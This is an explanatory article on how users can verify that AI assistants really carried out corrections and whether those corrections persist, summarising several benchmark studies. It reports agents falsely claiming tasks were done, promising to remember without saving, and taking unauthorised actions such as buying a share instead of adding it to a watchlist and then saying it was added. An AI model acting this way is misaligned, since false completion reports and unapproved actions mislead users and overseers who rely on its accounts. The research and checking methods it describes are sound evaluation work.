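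The customer-service test did make that comparison. A similar classifier, which used the wording of the closing message, reached about 83 per cent. When Advani had each method flag the most suspicious 10 per cent of conversations, the classifier caught 72 per cent of the false successes and the best judge caught 13 per cent. Half the classifier's flags were false alarms, so a person would still have to check them. The classifier also did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. So it suits a company with many similar conversations and past examples to train it on more than a single user with one quote.

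Yang and colleagues used different measures from Advani, so their results can't be compared directly. GPT-6 Astra is much newer than Advani's judges, which may explain part of the contrast. The tasks also differ, because FaithDetector has to find evidence for each claim, whereas Advani's judges gave one verdict on a whole conversation. A single verdict leaves more room for a confident tone to affect the result. A user who asks a second model for help should therefore ask it to list each claim with the matching line from the log, rather than ask whether the work looks finished.

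A second look can help even without new evidence. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, a fresh judge saw only the final camera images that the agents had already received. It recognised 70 per cent of Claude Code's false claims of success and 81 per cent of Codex's. The agents had made most of those claims without looking at the scene again. Giving a judge more of the log does not always help. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave judges the final answer alone, with the last 30 per cent of the log, or with the whole log. DeepSeek-V3.2 generally did better with some of the log than with none, but GPT-4o mini sometimes did worst with all of it. Xu and colleagues suggest that early drafts and tool errors distract the judge.

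Access to the work itself is more useful. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) let AI judges search the web, open files and query databases. These judges had an average F1 of only 0.72, though that was 0.13 higher than judges without the tools. The judges with tools ran on GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and newer models may do better.

Developers can also look inside the model for signs of a false report. Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers a model computes internally. The classifier ranked false reports above faithful ones 91 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 83 to 84 per cent for the best judges. They tested it only on three small open models, and users of commercial assistants have no access to the internal numbers it needs.

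### Whether agents recover from their errors

A user who finds a leftover 15 per cent has to ask the assistant to repair it, and then check the repair too. *SecondChance*, published in November 2026, measures how well agents make such repairs. It uses 129 errors that agents had made in simulated customer service, personal apps and other tool-based tasks. The researchers restored the records to their state just after each error and had other agents continue from there with one of four levels of help, for a total of 5,760 runs.

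| Help the agent received | GPT-6.1 Sol corrected the error | GPT-6.1 Sol fully recovered | All 12 models corrected the error | All 12 models fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| A notice that an earlier action was a mistake | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Which action was the mistake | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| A description of the error and a repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

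A run counted as a full recovery only if the agent corrected the error and finished the task. Where there was a user, the agent also had to tell them about the error, meet their request, follow the company's policy and make no false claims. The rates include 15 errors that the researchers proved could not be fixed and another 57 for which they knew of no fix, which makes them look worse. With a repair plan, GPT-6.1 Sol fully recovered 54 per cent of the time on the errors it attempted that had a known fix. Pointing out the mistake made little difference to most models, but explaining how to repair it helped considerably.

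Besides disclosure and consent, the human reviewers of a sample of conversations checked whether the incorrect fields had been corrected, whether the agent had met the user's requests or clearly said what was unfinished, and whether its statements about actions and costs matched the tool results. A user could ask the same questions about the discount.

The main score requires the agent to tell the user about the error but not to ask before repairing it. In a repeated test on 18 customer-service errors, GPT-6.1 Sol fully recovered in 32 of 54 runs when it knew which action was wrong. Only 2 of those 32 runs met a stricter standard that also required the agent to disclose the error and get the user's agreement before the repair. When the model had a repair plan that included asking the user, 43 of its 44 full recoveries met the stricter standard. The agents could ask for agreement, but they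 rarely did unless the instructions mentioned it.

A test of the whole task may pass while the error remains. In the personal-app tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the original test left the error in place, such as a duplicate payment. An assistant can also undo a correction later in the same run. In one group of tool-based tasks, agents with a repair plan corrected the error in 84 runs and then undid the correction in 13 of them. The user should therefore check the discount again after the assistant has finished everything else.

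Some errors can't be fully undone. In one case, a user asked an agent to add a company's shares to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for that, so it ordered a share instead and told the user that the stock was on the watchlist. The trading system could cancel the order but not remove it from the records. A wrong quote also can't be fully undone once the customer has read it, so the time to check it is before sending.

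The benchmark has weaknesses. Most of the agents were repairing another model's mistake, the users were simulated, and an AI judge decided whether the agent had told the user the truth. Two of the researchers agreed with the judge on all 60 answers they checked, but those answers came from only ten conversations.

### Blind spots and the cost of checking

Tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. In the study by Yang and colleagues, one agent had to create the same database indexes, which speed up searches, whether a table was new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete". But when a table already had a certain kind of key, a case the tests didn't cover, the code stopped before it created the indexes. Similarly, the two test customers for the discount rule would not show what happens to someone who asked for a quote last year but never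 bought anything.

A check can fail because the checker is wrong, even when the work is correct. Wei and colleagues ran their checking programs on 450 practice tasks, and the programs disagreed with an AI evaluator on 159. The program was wrong in 76 of these cases, for reasons such as a mistaken assumption about how an application stores its data. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of the 76. When a check fails, it is therefore worth looking at the quote before asking the assistant to change it again.

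The problem is more serious when the checker shares the assistant's mistake, because then the check passes. The checker that Yang, Jian and colleagues built never saw the agent's report, yet it approved 68 of the 76 flawed results that reached it. Most of them contained wrong values, and the checker had interpreted the source material in the same way as the agent. Its approval was almost no evidence that a result was correct, since 29 per cent of the results it approved were fully correct, compared with 28 per cent of all the results that reached it. The checker was more useful for finding missing or unsaved files. It sent 28 tasks back to the agent, six of which ended up fully correct, and without the checker the system's overall success rate fell from 26.9 to 23.1 per cent.

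Writing the checker separately removes some shared mistakes, but not all. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) uses a checking program that shares no code with the one it checks, but both follow the same written specification. If 30 out of 100 faulty quotes come from a misreading that every checker shares, adding checkers cannot reduce the number of missed faults below 30. The user needs a source that the assistant has not interpreted, such as an invoice that a colleague priced by hand for an existing customer.

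Some corrections, such as "make the covering email less formal", have no objective test. The user can set a few measurable requirements, such as short sentences and no "Dear Sir or Madam", but an email could meet them all and still sound stiff. The user can also show a colleague both versions, without saying which is newer, and ask which is less formal. This at least keeps the assistant's claim from influencing the answer. Layout is a partial exception, because a person can judge it by looking at the page even when a program can't. For example, Wei and colleagues found that a program may be unable to tell whether an arrow in a diagram connects two boxes.

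Checking also takes time, and not every correction deserves it. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the work is wrong even though the assistant said "done", d is the share of faults that the check catches, L is the loss if a fault gets through, and c is the cost of the check. In the earlier illustration, about 11 per cent of "done" reports were false. If a check takes one minute and catches 90 per cent of faults, it pays for itself when a missed fault would cost more than about ten minutes. If only 1 per cent of reports were false, the missed fault would have to cost nearly two hours. Reading the total on a draft takes a few seconds, so it is nearly always worthwhile. Testing two customers takes longer, but it makes sense for a template that will price hundreds of quotes, especially if the company saves the test and runs it again after each change.

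## Whether a correction lasts into later sessions

An assistant that gets a quote right today may still get next week's wrong. When the user writes "Use that from now on", the assistant has to recognise that the correction should last, store it along with what it applies to, retrieve it when a later task calls for it, and follow it. An assistant that replies "I'll remember that" may have done only the first.

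### Where "I'll remember that" can be false

Sometimes an assistant agrees to remember a correction but never saves it. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models in two agent programs with persistent memory, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each test, a scripted user made a claim during a five-message chat. When the agent agreed to remember the claim or apply it in future, it wrote the claim down 68.6 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide to how often assistants fail to store corrections, because many of the claims were questionable opinions that an agent might be right not to keep, and some agents may have agreed to apply a claim without promising to store it.

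The wording of a claim greatly affected whether it was saved. Hermes-Agent saved 23 per cent of claims phrased as passing opinions, 57 per cent of those phrased as a procedure for future tasks, and 74 per cent of those phrased as a note the user had written. OpenClaw saved 7 per cent of the opinions and 77 per cent of the procedures. A correction is therefore more likely to last if the user phrases it as a rule for later work, such as "For every new customer, use 12 per cent".

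An assistant can store a correction and still fail to apply it later. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, gave agents long conversation histories in which the user had accepted, ignored, revised or limited a standing arrangement. They traced each wrong action to the step where the agent lost the relevant information or failed to use it.

| Memory system | Lost when writing the note | Lost when retrieving it | Available but not followed | Other errors |
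|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 46% | 0% | 31% | 23% |
| Mem0 | 28% | 35% | 20% | 17% |
| A-Mem | 5% | 55% | 20% | 20% |
| MemOS | 12% | 24% | 47% | 17% |
| Whole history, no notes | 0% | 0% | 71% | 29% |

The most common fault differs between systems, so a remedy for one may do little for another. Perfect recall would not be enough, because when the agent had the whole history, most of its errors came from not following what it contained.

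### Having the rule and following it

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between having access to a correction and following it. They collected 142 corrections that one person had given coding agents over about two months, and turned 19 of them into new tasks with 29 checks. In one correction, the person told the agent to remove its debugging files before stopping, and an agent passed the check in a later task if it left none behind. The new tasks did not mention the preferences being checked. Six models attempted the tasks with five kinds of help.

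| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Notes retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All the rules, in ordinary language | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with a stated scope, checked during the work | 70.1% |

Agents passed nearly a third of the checks without help, presumably because some of the preferences were ordinary good practice, and failed the other 68.4 per cent. Mem0's notes cut the number of failures by about 16 per cent, showing agents all the rules cut it by 34 per cent, and checking the rules during the work cut it by 56 per cent.

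Agents that could see every rule still failed 45 per cent of the checks. Cutting the list to the relevant rules did not help, so the number of rules was probably not the main problem. Zhou and colleagues report that agents often acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plan, then delivered work that broke it. Others treated the preference as less important than finishing the task. A correction can also leave part of the error in place within a single conversation, but here the user has gone and may not notice.

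All the corrections came from one user, so the percentages partly reflect that person's preferences. Comparing the last two rows is more informative, because both used the same preferences and only the last added explicit conditions and checks.

### From a correction to a rule and a check

TellOnce is also the name of the system Zhou and colleagues built to turn corrections into rules. It works alongside an agent without changing the underlying model. A language model first checks whether each user message might contain a lasting correction. If so, the model reads the recent conversation to work out what the user was referring to, and must quote the user's exact words to support any rule it proposes.

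The next decision is how long the rule should last and where it applies. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is a temporary instruction, so TellOnce does not store it. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project. If the meaning or scope is unclear, TellOnce does not activate a rule. In the discount example, it would be sensible not to activate "for new customers only" until the user had explained what existing customers pay. But the assistant would have to ask, or the user would wrongly assume that it had stored the correction.

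TellOnce compares each new rule with those it already has, so that a changed rule replaces the old version instead of being stored alongside it. It removes a requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it. If a user who normally wants short answers writes "be detailed this time", the stored preference does not change.

TellOnce then selects a way to check the rule. A short program can check a simple requirement such as a word limit, while a language model checks rules that depend on meaning. If a rule is clear but TellOnce can't build a reliable check for it, the agent still receives the rule as guidance.

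Before using a check, TellOnce generates three to nine examples of work that follows the rule, work that breaks it and work to which the rule does not apply. The model then labels these examples in a separate call that does not include the intended answers. TellOnce uses the check only if the labels match the intended answers and the check gives the right result on every example.

In a later task, TellOnce can check a proposed action, a finished file or a draft reply, and each check has four possible verdicts. One rule that Zhou and colleagues describe requires the agent to keep comments explaining why a program needs a workaround.

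| Verdict | What the checker found |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | The edited comment still gives the reason, perhaps in different words |
| Violated | The workaround is still there, but the reason has gone |
| Not applicable | The edit was in another project or did not affect such a comment |
| Unknown | The checker does not have the earlier comment, so it cannot compare the two |

An "unknown" verdict prevents missing evidence from counting as success. The agent can continue after an "unknown" verdict, but the verdict can't cancel an earlier finding of a violation unless the work has changed. In the discount example, the verdict should be "unknown" if nothing shows whether the customer is new. Including this in the completion report would be more useful than writing "Done", because the user would know what to look up.

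When TellOnce finds a violation, it can block the action or prompt the agent to revise its work, up to three times for each user message. It then records any violation that remains.

### Results on later tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested the whole process by having simulated users correct agents during a set of learning tasks. They then froze the stored rules and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. One set of tasks, ClawArena, had information that changed as the agent worked, and the other, from MemoryArena, involved planning trips. The table shows the share of questions on which the agent broke at least one applicable user preference. PGMem was the best existing memory system in the comparison.

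| Tasks and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

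TellOnce had the lowest rate in every row, although its three-point lead over PGMem with GPT-5.6 Sol on travel is small compared with the variation between users. The agents completed about as many tasks while following the preferences as they had before.

The checks accounted for only part of the improvement. When GPT-5.6 Luna received all of TellOnce's rules as plain text on ClawArena, it broke a preference on 54.6 per cent of questions. Selecting the relevant rules lowered this to 49.8 per cent, and the full system lowered it to 34.7 per cent. On the travel tasks, the plain-text rules brought the rate down to 16.8 per cent, and the full system brought it to 13.6 per cent. A clear, well-scoped note can therefore produce much of the improvement even in a product without automatic checks.

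The results may somewhat overstate how well TellOnce works. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the final work. If it consistently misread a preference, the same violation could pass both the check and the scoring. Scoring was blind to which method had produced the work, but that would not prevent this error.

Testing each step separately shows how losses can build up. Of 120 instructions that should have become lasting rules, TellOnce recorded 105 (87.5 per cent) with the right behaviour, scope and conditions. It correctly stored none of the 72 instructions that were temporary or unclear. With 47 rules stored, it selected 93.3 per cent of those relevant to a task, but with 497 it selected only 80 per cent.

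If the steps are independent, the chance that a correction affects a later task is

w × g × o,

where w is the chance that the system records it properly, g the chance that it retrieves the rule when relevant, and o the chance that the agent then obeys it. With w at 87.5 per cent and an illustrative 80 per cent for o, the result is about 65 per cent with the small store and 56 per cent with the large one. The tests of w and g used different examples, so these are not estimates for a real user. They do show why a correction that worked in March could stop working in June without anyone having changed it.

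### Withdrawing a claim and editing the note

If an assistant has saved a note containing a wrong claim, correcting the claim in conversation may leave the note in place. Mao and colleagues tested this with one model, MiniMax-M3. After the first chat, the user either took back the claim or asked the assistant to correct or delete the saved note, in two messages. The researchers then started a new session and measured how often the answers still relied on the claim.

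| What the user did | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| Withdrew the claim in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| Asked the agent to edit the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |

Asking for an edit reduced later failures by about six percentage points, more than twice as much as withdrawing the claim did. These figures average four measures of reliance on the claim, for questions on the same subject as the first chat.

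Yet after the two editing messages, 75.2 per cent of the saved claims remained in Hermes-Agent's notes and 76.5 per cent in OpenClaw's. Failures across all the Hermes-Agent tests still fell surprisingly far, from 35.3 to 29.9 per cent, which is about the rate when the agent had saved nothing (30 per cent). If editing had only removed a quarter of the saved claims, and saved and unsaved claims were otherwise alike, the rate would have fallen only to about 34 per cent.

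One possible explanation is that the agent often amended notes instead of deleting them. The researchers detected saved claims partly by looking for shared words, so a note recording that the user no longer held a view could still count as containing that view. Whatever the reason, a user who asks for a deletion can't assume that the entry is gone.

Telling the agent to treat every note as unverified lowered failure rates further, to 27.8 and 29.4 per cent. But that instruction could also weaken corrections the user wants to keep. In the same study, newer models relied on saved claims less often, though saving a claim still raised their failure rate from 16.8 to 40.8 per cent.

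Fixing one entry may not fix others that the assistant derived from it. If the assistant has noted both "new customers get 15 per cent" and "a £2,000 order from a new customer comes to £2,040", correcting the first leaves the second wrong. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested this with 462 questions. Agents answered 90.7 per cent correctly when the source fact was right but an outdated conclusion remained, and 99.6 per cent when the researchers removed the conclusion. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1 per cent, so the extra text itself was not the problem.

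Deleting too much from memory can also make a correction useless. According to *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), an agent whose memory keeps a value without its source either repeats the old value or declines to answer when someone corrects it. For example, an assistant that has stored only "£2,040" can't work out the new total for a 12 per cent discount without the price of the goods and the tax rate.

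An error can return after a successful correction. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent in a simulated house had notes that placed it in the bathroom and described an empty pot as containing an unknown substance. An update corrected the location to the kitchen but kept the error about the pot. Later, the location became wrong again, and the claim about the pot disappeared, but the agent never recorded that the pot was empty. A user inspecting stored notes should therefore check that the right rule is there as well as that the wrong one is gone.

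*Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends that important entries keep their source, date and history of changes. It also points out that a correction has to reach any pending decision based on the old information. If the assistant has already scheduled a quote to go out on Friday, editing its notes on Thursday may not change that quote.

### Proposals the user never accepted

An assistant's notes can contain rules that the user never gave. In the scenarios that Chen and colleagues built, an assistant might propose to decline all future sales pitches without asking. The assistant should decline the next pitch in the version where the user accepts the proposal, but ask in the version where the user moves on to another subject.

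The researchers ran Hermes-Agent and another personal agent, OpenJarvis, with two models each. When these agents stored a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86 to 100 per cent of the time. Giving the agents memory also made them 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to carry out an ignored proposal. The agents handled both versions of a scenario correctly in only 6 to 21 per cent of pairs.

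This is a particular danger for read-back. If the assistant restates the discount rule as "New customers get 12 per cent and existing customers stay at 15", and the user replies only with a question about delivery, the assistant may store its wrong reading as a company rule even though nobody confirmed it. It could also store a casual suggestion as a rule, such as 5 per cent off large orders for existing customers.

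Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a separate record of each arrangement. It listed who proposed the arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applied and the dialogue that supported it. Software checked this record before the agent took an action with real consequences. With the LangMem memory system, unauthorised actions fell from 30 to 9 per cent for one model and from 44 to 8 per cent for the other. The share of pairs in which the agent handled both versions correctly rose from 17 to 36 per cent for the first model and from 21 to 51 per cent for the second. All the models were small and inexpensive, and larger models may do better.

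### Corrections applied to the wrong case

A valid correction does harm when the assistant applies it outside its scope. Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, give the example of an agent that is asked to search a database for people aged "at least 18" but writes a condition that means "over 18", which leaves out people who are exactly 18. The correction is to include them. If a later request is for people "strictly above" 18, the same correction produces the wrong list.

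Their system stores each correction with the old and new actions, the test results and the conditions under which it applies. On look-alike tasks, where the old correction would be wrong, the system used memory harmfully in 11.8 per cent of cases. When the researchers removed the conditions, the rate rose to 34.2 per cent. ReasoningBank, an existing memory system, had a rate of 27.6 per cent.

Matching an entry to the right task mattered as much as the quality of the entry. Matched corrections raised one agent's average score by 18.5 percentage points, but the same corrections lowered it by 1.1 points when they were assigned to the wrong decisions. These corrections applied to code, proofs and database searches and were tested automatically, so they had clearer conditions than many things a user might say in conversation. Even so, the system succeeded on only 49.8 per cent of the look-alike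 tasks.

Stored claims can also affect work on unrelated subjects. Mao and colleagues found that when later questions were in a different domain, answers relied on the earlier claim 43.4 per cent of the time if the agent had saved it and 17.8 per cent of the time if it had not.

*MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system from Huawei, tries to prevent such overreach by deciding whether each correction applies to the current task, to a particular type of situation or to all later work. If a correction applies to a type of situation, the system stores the conditions with it. For the discount, the entry should read "New customers get 12 per cent. Existing customers pay the list price. Applies to quotes prepared from today."

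### A test in a fresh session

The user can test in a few minutes whether a correction lasts. If the product displays its stored memories, the user should read the entry there instead of asking the assistant to recite it. The entry should cover the same details as a good restatement of the correction. The user should also look for older entries that contradict it and for rules they never agreed to.

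The user then starts a new conversation, with memory switched on and no old quote attached, and asks for a £3,000 quote for a new customer. In another new conversation, the user asks for the same quote for an existing customer. Neither request should mention the discount or the correction, because a reminder would make the test too easy. If the assistant can look up customers, giving a name is better than writing "a new customer", since real requests may not include that clue.

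| What the user finds | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| No entry | The assistant did not store the correction |
| An entry that omits existing customers | It stored the correction without its full scope |
| A correct entry, but £3,060 for the new customer | It did not retrieve the rule or did not obey it |
| £3,168 for the new customer and also for the existing one | It applied the rule too widely |
| £3,168 for the new customer and £3,600 for the existing one | None in these two cases |

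As with the price template, the user needs both totals to tell which rule the assistant followed. If the entry is right but a quote is wrong, the user can repeat the request and tell the assistant to check its notes on discounts first. A correct quote this time suggests that the assistant didn't retrieve the rule the first time, while another wrong quote suggests that it retrieved the rule but didn't follow it.

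Passing one test is limited evidence that a correction will last. An assistant that follows a rule 70 per cent of the time will probably pass a single test, but it has only about a 17 per cent chance of passing five in a row. The test is worth repeating after adding many other rules or switching to a new model. For something as important as a price, the company should also put the rule in its price template, so that the right total does not depend on the assistant's memory.

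### Ratings and reports to the developer

Many assistants have a thumbs-down button or a form for reporting a bad answer. These send feedback to the developer, which is separate from storing a correction for the user's later sessions, so a user should not expect a report to change later answers.

The user can confirm that they sent the report, especially if the product shows a receipt. They usually can't tell from the product itself whether anyone read the report, whether the developer used it in training or whether it led to a later change. A right answer from a new version is weak evidence that the report had any effect, because the developer will have changed many other things too. A reply or release note listing the fault as fixed would be stronger evidence. The user could then repeat the original request with memory switched off, to rule out a stored note as the cause of the improvement.

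A thumbs-down rating also doesn't show whether the problem was the discount, the total or the tone of the email, or where the correction should apply. A written report can include these details, but a developer could not sensibly train one company's discount policy into a model that other companies use. Reports are better suited to faults in the product, such as an assistant that replies "I'll remember that" and stores nothing.
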